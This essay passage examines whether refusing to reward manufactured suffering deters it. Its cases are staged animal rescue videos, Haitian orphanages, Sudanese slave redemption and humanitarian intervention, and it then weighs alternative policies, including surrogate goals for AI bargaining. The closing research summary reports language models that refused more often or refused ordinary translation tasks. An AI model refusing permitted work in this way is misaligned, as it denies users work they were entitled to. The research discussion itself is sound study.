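| Staged animal rescues | Kittens, puppies, monkeys and other animals | Video makers | Viewers, donors and platforms |
| Orphanages that recruit children | Children and their families | Directors, recruiters and sometimes parents | Foreign donors and volunteers |
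| Slave redemption in Sudan | Captives and their villages | Raiders and middlemen | Foreign charities |
| Rebellion in the hope of rescue | Civilians | Rebel leaders | Governments able to intervene |

### Staged animal rescues

Some video makers bury a kitten or trap a puppy, film themselves saving it, and earn money from views and donations. Asia for Animals' *Spot the Scam* summarises a report on the practice by the Social Media Animal Cruelty Coalition (SMACC), a group of animal protection organisations. Over six weeks the coalition recorded 1,022 links to what appeared to be staged rescues. According to The Petition Site, people had watched 605 of them a total of 572,013,959 times, an average of about 945,000 views each. The veterinary news site MRCVSonline reports that 47.7 percent of the material was on Facebook.

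This is good evidence that such videos are common and attract viewers, but it doesn't show what share of rescue videos are fake. The coalition's members searched for suspicious videos, and one of them, Lady Freethinker, supplied 417 of the links. They also had to judge from the footage whether a rescue was staged. The 1,022 links don't necessarily represent 1,022 animals, since one animal can appear in several videos. Born Free, another member, says the animals' fate afterwards is uncertain.

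The case for refusal is unusually strong for staged rescue videos, because rewarding them relieves no suffering. The animal has already been buried and rescued by the time anyone watches, so even slight deterrence reduces total suffering. The exception is a donation that really pays a vet. Credibility is also less of an obstacle than with kidnappers, because a video maker can see what his last video earned and doesn't have to believe anyone's pledge.

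However, a viewer rewards the video's maker by watching, before he can judge the video, and an angry comment counts as engagement too. Suppose 1,000 views bring in $1 and a rescue costs $50 to stage. An average video on the coalition's list would earn about $945, so it would need to lose about 95 percent of its audience before it stopped being profitable. Viewers are unlikely to achieve that by individually choosing not to watch. A platform could make the video unprofitable by removing it or withholding the advertising money, if it could recognise the fakes and their makers didn't move to another platform.

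SMACC has appealed to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube to act. In RSPCA Australia's May podcast *Animals on Social Media* (2026), SMACC's Nicola O'Brien said the coalition was still finding lots of fake rescues on some of the biggest platforms. Those platforms evidently don't enforce whatever rules they have well enough to keep the videos off. A single six-week count can't show whether any rule has reduced the number of animals that people harm for the camera. That would require counts from before and after a platform cut off the money.

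### Orphanages that recruit children

Lumos, an international children's charity, estimates in *Funding Haitian Orphanages at the Cost of Children's Rights* that foreign supporters give Haitian orphanages more than $100 million a year, nearly five times the annual budget of Haiti's social affairs ministry. In an earlier report on trafficking, Lumos (2016) described orphanage directors who pay "child-finders" to recruit children, and sometimes pay the families as well. It found this pattern repeatedly, but also said that some Haitian orphanages began with the best intentions and try to provide adequate care.

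Most of the children are not orphans. In Christian Today's *Haitian aid workers worry American Christian donors could worsen crisis*, a child protection manager at Catholic Relief Services says that more than 80 percent have families who could be traced. Many parents gave up their children so the children would get regular meals, health care and schooling. These families' poverty is real, but donations may have caused the separation. A donor who sees a hungry child may therefore be responding to real hunger with the wrong remedy.

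An orphanage director may also gain by keeping the children in poor conditions. Suppose he receives $1,000 a year for each child and spends $400, which leaves him $600. If he cuts his spending to $200 and donations rise to $1,200 because the children look thinner, he keeps $1,000. The evidence that directors recruit children for money is better than the evidence that they neglect them to make them look needy, because the children would look the same if a director were simply pocketing donations. *How traffickers exploit children in Haiti's orphanages*, by Cohen for CNN, reports that the money hardly ever reaches the children.

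Nobody knows how many orphanages work this way. Only 15 percent of those in Haiti have registered, the others publish no accounts, and no official system records the children who enter or leave. *Urgent action needed to halt trafficking of children in world's orphanages* (Kelly, 2021) reports Lumos's estimate that 5.4 million children worldwide live in institutions that can't meet their needs, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them recruiters brought in.

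Lumos says that governments and others increasingly recognise recruiting children to raise donations as a form of trafficking. Better Care Network's *Cycles of Exploitation* describes a later report that includes a model law by the barrister Parosha Chandran against trafficking linked to institutions. A model law has no force until a legislature adopts it, and enforcement can be weak even where a director's conduct is already criminal. Cohen reports that when Lumos was working with the Haitian government to close five orphanages, the authorities had arrested none of the owners.

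*Most children In Haitian orphanages aren't orphans* (Zabludovsky, 2022) describes one case in which the authorities acted. After a boy disappeared from the Sœurs Rédemptrices de Nazareth orphanage in 2011, Haiti's child welfare agency reportedly found three children there so malnourished that they had to go to hospital. Police arrested the founder on charges of kidnapping and trafficking. But when the orphanage closed, the children went to other orphanages, which could also use them to raise money.

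The deterrence argument applies fairly well to directors who recruit for profit, because they can count their donations and have little to gain from an orphanage that brings in no money. But if the money stops, a child already living in an orphanage may lose her meals before anyone takes her home. Finding out whether withdrawing donations reduces suffering would require following both the children who leave and the families that recruiters might have approached next. The estimates of money entering Haiti don't cover either group, and the lack of records would make both hard to follow.

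### How buying slaves affects their number

From the mid-1980s, during Sudan's civil war, militias from the Baggara tribes raided Dinka villages in the south and carried off women and children as slaves. The government armed the militias as a cheap way of fighting southern rebels. Dinka families had long paid to get relatives back when they could find them. From 1995, foreign Christian groups also paid to free slaves. The best known, Christian Solidarity International (CSI), was paying about $35 per slave in 2000, according to Middle East Forum's *Slavery in the Sudan*.

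The economists Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger analysed such purchases in *Some Simple Analytics of Slave Redemption*, a chapter of *Buying Freedom* (2007), which Kwame Anthony Appiah and Martin Bunzl edited. Redeemers, who buy slaves in order to free them, add to the demand from people who want slaves for their labour. This raises the price, so slaveholders buy fewer slaves and raiders capture more people. Whether redemption mostly frees existing victims or mostly creates new ones depends on which group responds more to the price.

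A textbook example by Cowen and Tabarrok, in *Slave Redemption When the Supply Curve Is Not Perfectly Inelastic*, and its companion, Macmillan's *Slave Redemption Works Best*, show the two situations with invented numbers:

| | No redeemers | Redeemers, captures don't respond to price | Redeemers, captures respond to price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $15 | $50 | $30 |
| People captured | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,200 |
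| People freed | 0 | 800 | 1,600 |
| People left in slavery | 1,000 | 200 | 600 |

If raiders don't capture more people in response to redemption, the redeemers spend $40,000 and leave 800 fewer people in slavery, at a cost of $50 per person. If raiders do respond, the redeemers spend $48,000 and free 1,600 people, but 1,200 of them would not have been captured if no one were paying to free captives. The number of people in slavery therefore falls by only 400, at a cost of $120 per person. A charity that reports how many people it has freed will look more successful in the second case, even though it reduces slavery by less.

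More generally, suppose that each extra dollar in price leads raiders to capture s more people and slaveholders to buy d fewer. The share of rescuers' purchases offset by new captures is then s/(s + d). In the example with responsive captures, s is 80 and d is about 27, so the share is about 75 percent. It can't exceed 100 percent as long as slaveholders don't buy more when the price rises. In *Fusion*, Bunzl recounts that he had feared freeing one slave might lead raiders to capture more than one, but economists persuaded him that buying ten people's freedom leads to at most ten new captures and probably fewer.

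Ransom kidnapping is the extreme case. If kidnappers have no other customers and gain nothing else from a capture, d is zero, and every ransom pays for a capture that would not have happened if nobody paid. In a slave market, other buyers remain when foreign charities refuse to buy. A policy of refusal could discourage the additional raids that the charities' money encourages, but not the raids that supply slaveholders.

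Even if slavery falls, suffering may not, because more people are captured. Suppose capture causes suffering u and the enslavement that follows causes v. In the responsive example, total suffering changes from 1,000u + 1,000v to 2,200u + 600v, which is a fall only if v is more than three times u. In Sudan u was very large. Raiders often killed the men, stole the cattle and burned the village, and they beat or raped captives on the journey north. Rogers and Swinnerton (2004), in *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves*, quote the scholar Jok Madut Jok, whose account suggests that life could become less harsh once a captive had been in a household for some time. That would make v smaller and redemption hard to defend. John Eibner, who ran CSI's programme, described endless work, torture and sexual abuse after capture, which would make v large too.

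### Why a steady price proves little

Defenders of redemption pointed out that the price of a slave hadn't risen. Jok observed that it stayed at around $50 after the foreigners arrived, and one CSI redeemer said he wouldn't pay more than that. In the supply-and-demand analysis, a steady price would suggest that the redeemers had little effect on raids. Rogers and Swinnerton show why a steady price doesn't imply this if a raider needs time to find a buyer.

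Suppose a slave's labour is worth $100 to an owner. A raider and a buyer with equal bargaining power agree on $50. If the raider has a one-in-twelve chance of finding a buyer each month, he expects to wait about a year. If he values money 2 percent less for each month he has to wait, $50 after 12 months is worth about $39 to him on the day of the raid. If redeemers shorten the wait to three months, it's worth about $47. A raider who needs $45 to cover his costs would therefore raid only when the wait is shorter, although the price is $50 in both cases.

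In this model redemption still reduces the number of people who end up with slaveholders, because the extra captures are fewer than the redemptions. But redeemers who offer $50 can only buy people whom raiders have captured and not yet sold, since an owner who sold a slave would lose $100 worth of labour. To free people already working for owners, redeemers would have to offer at least $100. That might also reduce raiding if enough slaveholders began selling and made it harder for raiders to find buyers. CSI's price limit may therefore have prevented the purchases most likely to free existing slaves, although some real owners would sell for less than the model assumes.

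### What the buyers replied

In CSI's strongest reply to its critics, Eibner said that the government used the raids to break southern resistance and let the militias keep whatever they seized. If so, captures depended mainly on the war, and s was small. Human Rights Watch agreed in *Slavery and Slave Redemption in the Sudan* (2002) that the raiders seemed at first to want mainly to take cattle and weaken the Dinka, with slaves a secondary aim. It worried that foreign money could change this, and might undermine local agreements in which the Baggara stopped raiding in exchange for dry-season pasture. Eibner thought redemption supported those agreements, because CSI had joined a network of Arabs and Dinka who were already bringing captives home.

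In a 2002 statement that Rogers and Swinnerton quote, CSI added that raids and abductions had fallen since 1998 while its own purchases increased, and that a UN investigator had confirmed the trend. The fall counts against the most alarming predictions. But in 1999 the main rebel army, the SPLA, began arming young men who guarded Dinka cattle, and it reportedly moved troops into the area. There were also other efforts to stop the raids. The *Slavery Report* from iAbolish, an anti-slavery campaign, says the raids are believed to have stopped by 2002, at the time of the peace talks. Any of this could have outweighed an effect of redemption, whether redemption increased raids or reduced them.

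Nobody measured that effect. Human Rights Watch says the region had almost no systematic records of who was missing, which also made it hard to verify who the redeemers were buying. Even the evidence on prices is inconsistent, since some families complained that foreigners were raising the cost of recovering their relatives. Rogers and Swinnerton found no data that could settle the question and advised extreme caution where capture is so violent.

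In February 2002 newspapers reported that some of the people presented as slaves had never been enslaved. SPLA soldiers had posed as Arab traders, and officials admitted that some of the children had never been captives. Christianity Today's *The Human Side to Armageddon* (2002) recounts an Italian missionary's allegation that when people were asked whether they had been captives, interpreters instead asked whether they had suffered in the war. The article also refers readers to a detailed rebuttal. Eibner told CBS News he was "absolutely sure" that the money freed real women and children. Carol Bellamy, then head of UNICEF, accepted that he had freed some real slaves, but far fewer than he claimed.

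A child borrowed for an afternoon suffers much less than a captive, so this kind of fraud may have done less direct harm than a real increase in raiding. But it still sent donors' money to an army. It also shows how little the buyers could verify, even though they met the people whose freedom they were buying. Most donors to an orphanage never meet the children they are paying to help.

Jim Jacobson of Christian Freedom International had personally bought the freedom of a dozen slaves, but after two trips to Sudan in 1999 he decided that redemption was fuelling the slave economy and the war, Christianity Today reported. CSI continued to redeem slaves. An undated article, MinistryWatch's *Christian Solidarity International “Slave Rescue” Efforts Face Scrutiny*, says that CSI now offers slaveholders cattle vaccine instead of cash, at a cost of about $250 a case. Vaccine is harder to spend on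 weapons, but it still rewards people for holding slaves. The article also says that CSI claims to have freed 100,000 people since 1995.

### Rebels who expect a rescue

Kuperman (2008), in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, argues that governments that send aircraft or troops to stop a massacre may reward the people who provoked it. A car owner with theft insurance may park somewhere less safe, or even arrange the car's theft. Similarly, Kuperman thinks that rebels who expect foreign protection may start a war they couldn't otherwise risk, and that some deliberately attack officials so that the state will retaliate against the rebels' own civilians.

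Suppose a group's leaders value winning at 100 and lose 30 by rebelling, whether or not they win. They have a 10 percent chance of winning alone and a 60 percent chance with foreign help. They stay quiet if they expect no help, but rebel if they think the probability of help is above 40 percent. They ignore most of the deaths in the villages unless they care about the villagers. Foreign help may also arrive too late to prevent those deaths but still bring the leaders victory.

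Kuperman cites a study in which the victims' group had challenged the state's authority in at least 30 of 44 episodes of mass killing between 1943 and 1988. Another researcher classified at least 11 of 19 genocides as retaliation for a real or perceived threat. Jon Western, whom Kuperman cites as a critic, disputes this interpretation. Even if it is right, the counts show only that states often massacre groups that rebel, not that the groups rebelled because they expected a rescue. Many of these killings also took place during the Cold War, when humanitarian intervention was rarer. To link rebellion to the expectation of rescue, Kuperman relies on case studies of Bosnia and Kosovo, and two cases can make a mechanism plausible without showing how common it is.

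The theory also has to explain why the prospect of intervention would encourage rebels without frightening the state into restraint. Kuperman suggests several reasons, including that each side may believe what it wants to believe about foreign intentions, and that a state may accept the risk of intervention to deter other groups from rebelling. He also acknowledges that interventions have saved thousands of lives, that the prospect of one may have prevented some violence, and that much genocidal violence has other causes.

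Bílková, in *Some Caution, Please*, objects that moral hazard needs redefining before it fits humanitarian intervention. One difference from insurance is that the rebels take the risk while other people bear most of the loss. *International Rescue and Mediated Consequences* challenges, on moral grounds, the assumption that harms resulting from other people's choices must count against an intervention when judging its proportionality. This objection may affect who deserves blame for a massacre, but an estimate of how much suffering a policy causes still has to include the victims.

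If 10,000 civilians die with intervention and 15,000 without it, refusal saves lives when it deters more than a third of such wars, by the earlier threshold (1 − h/H). If prompt intervention would keep the deaths to 3,000, refusal has to deter more than 80 percent. Kuperman's argument therefore depends as much on his claim that help is usually late or inadequate as on his claim about the rebels' motives. A Belfer Center brief on Libya makes the stronger claim that NATO's 2011 intervention multiplied the death toll at least sevenfold. That figure compares the actual war with an unobserved one in which NATO stayed out.

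Refusal is also hard to make credible. In 1998 NATO said it didn't want to become the air force of the Kosovo Liberation Army, a rebel group, but Kuperman writes that it ended up serving as exactly that. One government's restraint may not be enough, because rebels need only one powerful state to help them. No one has ruled out intervention in some countries but not others in a way that would let researchers measure the effect on rebellion.

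In *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (EPS, 2007), Kuperman proposes that governments should not intervene on behalf of rebels unless the state's retaliation is grossly disproportionate. This exception gives the state a reason to limit its retaliation, since restraint keeps foreign forces out. But it also gives rebels who want those forces a reason to provoke the worst retaliation they can.

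## Policies that need weaker conditions

Flat refusal fails when manipulators haven't heard of it, don't believe it, have already committed or gain something else from the suffering. Four other policies work under weaker conditions, though each has its own.

| Policy | What it can do without | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding with a fixed probability | Refusal in every case | Knowledge of the manipulator's costs and gains, and his belief in the stated probability |
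| Giving the reward regardless of the suffering | Withholding help, or telling manufactured distress from other distress | A reward cheap enough to give widely, which the manipulator doesn't control |
| Punishing the manipulator | Refusal | A manipulator whom somebody can catch |
| Adopting a surrogate goal | Deterrence | A threatener who believes in the new goal and wants only the concession |

### Conceding some of the time

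A kidnapper who spends 20 to win 100, with no side benefit, needs more than a 20 percent chance of getting paid to expect a profit. If the responder concedes in 19 percent of cases, the kidnapper expects to receive 19, which is less than he spends. A kidnapper who understands this won't kidnap anyone, just as he wouldn't under flat refusal. But if kidnappers go ahead anyway in 100 cases, the responder relieves 19 cases, and total suffering is 443 instead of the 500 under flat refusal (counting 2 for a relieved case and 5 for an unrelieved one, as before).

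That improvement is small because the reward of 100 is five times the cost. The share of manipulators who have to know and believe the policy falls only from 60 percent to 55. If the reward is only 25, the responder can safely concede 79 percent of the time, which lowers the total for the 100 cases to 263. The share then falls to 24 percent.

The post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* makes the general argument with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose they are dividing 12 sweets and a fair split is six each. If the proposer keeps seven, the other player accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than six sweets, so he would do better to offer the fair split. The other player still usually gets five sweets, whereas someone who always refused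 unfair offers would get none.

The calculation is correct, and it also applies to threats. Alice's original threat was profitable only if Bob paid more than a third of the time, so he can pay slightly less often than that without encouraging her. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, he could pay 83 percent of the time. Under this rule, Bob can give in most often to threats that would also badly hurt the threatener if carried out.

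But the responder has to know what the manipulator stands to gain and lose. If the ransom is worth 150 to the kidnapper, a 19 percent chance of getting it is worth 28.5, so he goes ahead. The post acknowledges this and recommends always refusing anyone whose payoffs are unknown.

A bigger difficulty is that manipulators differ. Suppose 40 out of 100 go ahead whatever the responder does, and the effort required of the other 60 is spread evenly between 0 and 100. Flat refusal and constant yielding both produce total suffering of 200. Conceding half the time produces 245, because it attracts 30 of the 60 and leaves half of all cases unrelieved. Occasional concessions help only if almost nobody can produce the suffering easily. That may be true of kidnapping, which takes guards and a hiding place, but a child can scream with almost no effort.

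It is also harder to demonstrate that you concede with a set probability than that you always refuse. Over 20 cases, a responder who concedes 19 percent of the time will concede about four times. One who concedes 30 percent of the time will concede four times or fewer about a quarter of the time, so manipulators can't reliably distinguish the two even from a long record. A commenter under the post asked how anyone could announce such a policy without being accused of "gambling with lives". Another suggested publishing statistics on past decisions, but a government would still have to explain to a family why the draw went against them.

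Manipulators can also ask again. If a kidnapper gets a new 19 percent chance each time he repeats his demand, making it twice raises his chance of success to 34 percent. To prevent this, the responder has to decide once for each hostage and never reconsider, which may be as hard as refusing. Commenters found the same weakness in the ultimatum game. One added that a player who ignores every later offer will miss good deals when the other side has honestly changed its mind. Another objected that a threatener can also adopt a policy that ignores the target's policy, which creates the same deadlock as when both sides try to commit first.

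Conceding at random does not prevent compulsive distress. Refusing help in 81 of every 100 cases results in total suffering of 443, compared with 200 under constant help. The policy may be even worse for a learner, since occasional rewards can keep the behaviour going.

### Giving the reward regardless

The condition for producing suffering, p·R + B > c, assumes that a manipulator who holds back gets nothing. If he would get the reward anyway with probability p₀, he goes ahead only when

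(p − p₀)·R + B > c

Flat refusal lowers the probability of reward to zero, both with suffering and without it. A responder can remove the incentive equally well by always giving the reward, whether or not anyone suffers.

Noncontingent reinforcement is behaviour analysts' term for giving a reward on a schedule, whatever the person does. If tests show that a boy hits his head to get attention, an adult gives him attention on a timer, perhaps every ten seconds at first. He no longer needs to hit his head to get attention, and hitting it doesn't bring attention any sooner. Under extinction, he would lose the attention that hitting his head used to bring.

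In the earlier mixture of four kinds of producer, refusal led to total suffering of 275 at first and 125 once the learners had stopped. If everyone gets relief regardless, and the relief works as well as before, the totals fall to 110 and 50. Most of the difference comes from people whose distress doesn't depend on the reward, who now get help without the responder having to identify them.

The review *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* cites Richman and colleagues' meta-analysis of single-case studies, which found a large reduction in problem behaviour (effect size −1.58). Because such studies compare each person with themselves, this figure isn't comparable with effect sizes from ordinary group trials. In 27 consecutive applications by Phillips and colleagues, which the review also cites, the method was generally effective when other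 people's responses maintained the behaviour, but clinicians often had to add something when the behaviour was its own reward.

*Food Selectivity in Children with Autism*, which gives guidelines for clinicians, adds that noncontingent reinforcement may suit some people better than extinction because extinction has side effects.

At a conference in 1997, a sceptic called the approach unrealistic. He was probably thinking of B. F. Skinner's "superstition" experiment, in which pigeons that received food at fixed intervals began repeating whatever they had been doing when it arrived. A timer might likewise deliver attention just after the boy hits his head, and so reinforce the hitting. According to the review, research has mostly not borne out this fear, although leading researchers still take the risk seriously.

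*A Retrospective Consecutive Controlled Case Series Analysis of the Assessment and Treatment* describes a simple precaution used in the hospital treatment of autistic children who ran away from carers. If a child ran off, the therapists delayed the next scheduled item by five seconds so that it would not seem to result from running. In one treatment, they gradually lengthened the interval between items from ten seconds to 30, but the items alone did not reduce running enough, so they added hand-holding.

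Some successes may have a different explanation. *Resolving Barriers to Continence for Children with Disabilities* describes a case in which free access to a mobile phone during bathroom visits reduced damage to toilet lids from 1.5 acts a minute to 0.1. The phone competed with the behaviour, but nothing in the account shows that the damage had previously earned the person access to it, so the phone may simply have kept them busy.

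Outside a clinic, the main obstacle is cost. Attention is easy to give, but a government can't pay every potential kidnapper not to take hostages. If 1,000 people could take a hostage and only 100 would, the government would have to pay 1,000 people instead of 100, and any of them might then take a hostage to get a second payment.

The approach looks more promising for cultivated suffering. A free clinic that treats every child in a district may heal a child beggar's bad leg, and it gives nothing extra for the injury to the man who runs the group. Free school meals reach poor children at home, so parents have less reason to hand them to an orphanage. The help has to bypass the manipulator, and it must not depend on anything he can make worse. If a charity gives $1,000 to whichever of ten children looks most ill, the man gains by making one of them ill. Giving each child $100 removes that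 incentive, but a seriously ill child then gets only a tenth of what she might have had.

### Punishing the kidnapper and paying him anyway

Another way to reduce manufactured suffering is to catch and punish the manipulator and break up his group. Jenkins concludes that the most important factor in reducing kidnappings appears to be what happens to the kidnappers. Kidnappings decline where the authorities catch kidnappers, punish them severely and destroy their gangs.

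In the model, punishment raises c, which already includes some risk of arrest. Suppose a prison sentence would be as bad for a kidnapper as losing 400. Each extra percentage point in his chance of capture then adds 4 to c. If families always pay the ransom of 100, an extra 20 points deters him. If he also has a side benefit of 25, which would make any refusal policy fail, deterring him takes about 26 points. If families refuse half the time and he has no side benefit, 7.5 points is enough.

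The policy therefore doesn't require anyone to abandon a hostage. In the United States, families of domestic kidnap victims routinely negotiate and pay ransoms, often with the FBI's help. Jenkins opposes ransom payments by the American government but has been involved in cases where others paid. He sees no contradiction, because he thinks governments' responsibility for catching kidnappers doesn't rule out private efforts to save a life.

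Punishment also works whoever pays the ransom, so a kidnapper can't escape it by demanding money from a family instead of a government, though he may move to a country with weaker police. If the authorities destroy his group, its kidnappings stop even if nobody knew or believed their policy. Jenkins's finding doesn't separate this effect from deterrence. It is also a judgement from historical cases, and countries that catch kidnappers probably differ in other ways from those that don't. The statistical work discussed earlier found that terrorists' deaths generally did not curb kidnappings, though killing some members does much less damage to a group than destroying it.

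Families and charities usually can't punish anyone, and Malian authorities can hardly arrest JNIM's kidnappers in territory the state doesn't control. Punishment also makes little sense when the manipulator and the victim are the same person, as with self-injury or a hunger strike, because it hurts the person the responder wants to help.

Punishment can do harm even when it targets kidnappers. A kidnapper who faces life in prison for the kidnapping alone has less reason to leave a witness alive, so a harsher penalty may raise H. The governments that crushed the Brazilian and Uruguayan guerrillas also tortured prisoners, and any estimate of how much suffering they prevented has to account for that torture.

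### How a surrogate goal is supposed to work

A surrogate goal aims to make threats harmless when they are carried out, while leaving the number of threats about the same. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines someone who wants money but cares more about staying alive. An extortionist could threaten to kill her unless she pays. So she changes her values to also care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. The extortionist learns of this and threatens to make the sphere instead. She is as likely to pay as before, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

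A surrogate goal can greatly reduce losses even if extortion continues. Suppose Alice threatens Bob 100 times and he pays half the time. He loses $50,000 in payments and $500,000 from the threats she carries out. If she instead threatened a surrogate goal that cost her the same to attack, he would lose only the $50,000. Her profit would be $25,000 either way.

Baumann sets out several requirements for this to work:

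- The new goal should not interfere with ordinary life. Platinum spheres of that size are rare enough to ignore. Better still, the agent could care about them only when someone makes one as a threat, but then it must be able to tell a threat from an offer of trade.
- It should be hard to attack both goals at once. "Prevent murder" would be a bad surrogate for someone who fears death, because one killing violates both. If the harm from a sphere grows with its size, a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten a bigger sphere without adding a death threat.
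- The threatener has to believe that the agent really cares. Once she does care, she has a reason to hide it, so it is easier to announce the change before making it.
- The surrogate should be about as attractive a target as the original. If it is less attractive, threateners may punish the agent for adopting it, and will aim at what she originally cared about. If it is more attractive, she will face more extortion.

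The sphere would fail the last requirement because it would weigh about 880 kilograms, making it much more expensive than a gun for most extortionists. Baumann recognises that such costs vary between threateners and change over time, and suggests choosing a surrogate goal that becomes more or less vulnerable as the original goal does.

Surrogate goals are harder to use when a threat affects several people. A threat to kill someone also threatens relatives who want her to live. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, no single harmless threat will put pressure on the whole family, so an extortionist may prefer the death threat.

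Surrogate goals also require a threatener who cares only about the concession. An armed group that kidnaps engineers to frighten foreign companies out of Mali would gain nothing from destroying a harmless substitute. Most responders also can't change what they care about. Baumann thinks the idea is more realistic for advanced AI systems, whose designers could build in the surrogate goal from the start.

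### Why the threat might return to its original target

Baumann's later post *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes two main obstacles. One is private information. Suppose Bob chooses a surrogate that he thinks would cost Alice $500 to attack, the same as pressing the button. But she knows she can press the button for $300, so she threatens his money as before. Bob could make the surrogate more attractive to her, for instance by giving in to threats against it more often. This would deflect more threats, but he would also pay her more.

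The other obstacle is that people usually judge what someone values by what he does. Bob locks his doors and insures his house, so everyone can see that he cares about his property. If his surrogate goal never affects his everyday behaviour, nobody can see that he has it. He could waste some money pursuing it to convince people, but that again reduces the benefit. Baumann hopes that designers might make the goals of advanced AI systems directly visible to others.

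Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, objected that a modified agent might not stay modified. Once it cares about spheres, it has the same reason as before to protect what it cares about, and might adopt another surrogate or delete the first. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its new goals. An updateless agent wouldn't need to modify itself, because it could follow the policy of treating threats against spheres as serious.

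A more practical worry is that people will bargain harder once conflict hurts them less. In the example of 100 threats, Bob's agent gives in half the time. Refusals no longer harm Bob, so he would like the agent to refuse every time and save the remaining $50,000. If Alice expects this, she gains nothing by threatening the surrogate and goes back to threatening Bob's money. The surrogate protects Bob only if his agent keeps paying to prevent something Bob doesn't mind.

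DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* compares this to moral hazard and discusses how an agent could reassure the other side. The agent might show that it is making the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the scheme. A stricter test is whether it would have made the same demands if it had known from the start that the other side would not take part. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter test is necessary.

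DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may have to come before any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal stands to lose when someone attacks that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If its designers fix the demands first, they have nothing at stake in the harmless threats and may ask for too much. DiGiovanni also worries that a developer could rule out surrogate goals by accident, for example by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval, even when no human is left to ask.

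### Bargaining over a harmless version of the conflict

Surrogate goals belong to a wider class that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer named safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to the way people bargain that leave everyone at least as well off, however they would have bargained otherwise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken, with these payoffs for the two players:

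| What the players choose | Original game | Replacement game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| The first dares, the second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| The first swerves, the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the replacement game, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and a binding agreement turns the two notes into real moves and payments. If both write "dare", they crash in only five cases out of 12 and otherwise both swerve. Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. The players don't have to agree about who would have won, because every outcome is at least as good for both as the one it replaces.

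However, both players must be able to bind themselves, and a kidnapper and a family can't sign an enforceable contract. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such improvements exist in more games if players can also commit to destroying some of their own gains, paying each other or selling an outsider a stake in the result. In their tests on random games, payments between players helped most. These results assume that players can make the commitments, and don't show how often real opponents can.

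*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses another method, called renegotiation. Each side writes a program to bargain for it. If the programs' original choices would lead to a wasteful conflict, and both programs support renegotiation, they replace that outcome with one that is better for both sides. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AI systems that agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

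### Teaching language models to care about burnt money

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can treat a harmless threat as it would a harmful one. The surrogate goal was to prevent a threatener from burning his own banknotes. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will pay to spread rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead.

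The researchers wrote 101 such scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. Each also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas. They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt this one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples so that it would respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then had it translate any such threat into the ordinary version, and finally asked for a response to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
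- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation.

Bob is tempted to refuse once he knows that a threat is harmless. A model that knows it is facing a surrogate threat might give in less often for the same reason. The three-step procedure addresses this by using separate conversations, so that the model that makes the final decision sees only the ordinary threat.

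The main measure was the squared difference between two probabilities. If a model originally gave in to the threat of rumours 30 percent of the time and now gives in to the threat of burning money 50 percent of the time, the difference is 0.2 and its square is 0.04. The researchers estimated each probability from 20 responses, averaged the squared differences over the scenarios, and corrected for sampling error.

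Fine-tuning came closest to the original behaviour, followed closely by the three-step procedure, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning on the model's own earlier responses worked better than fine-tuning on responses from the more powerful GPT-4.

The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn without any threat, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 when it didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, perform much worse on general ability tests, apparently because Claude refused to answer more often.

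These models are now old. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024. It refused to translate threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios had usable three-step results. A newer model might follow the simple prompt better, or might more readily identify burning someone else's money as harmless to its user.

The scenarios were also simple. Each offered a choice between giving in and refusing, and each harmless threat had an obvious harmful counterpart. If the restaurant owner could also answer the rumours with advertisements, it wouldn't be clear what the matching response to burnt money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. Their experiments had no live threatener, so they didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and choose to burn money instead of spreading rumours.

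## What remains of the argument for refusal when the conditions fail

Once a kidnapper holds a citizen, the government often can't arrest anyone, and it can't make itself care about a platinum sphere instead of the citizen. It has to concede or refuse. The argument that it should always refuse rests on six premises.

| Premise | What removes it |
|---|---|
| Manipulators know of the policy and believe the responder will keep to it. | They miss the announcement, or exceptions and secret payments make them doubt it. |
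| They produce the suffering for the reward. | The distress is compulsive, or the side benefit exceeds the cost. |
| They decide after they could have foreseen the policy. | They committed themselves earlier. |
| Nobody else will reward them. | They can turn to a family, a company or another government. |
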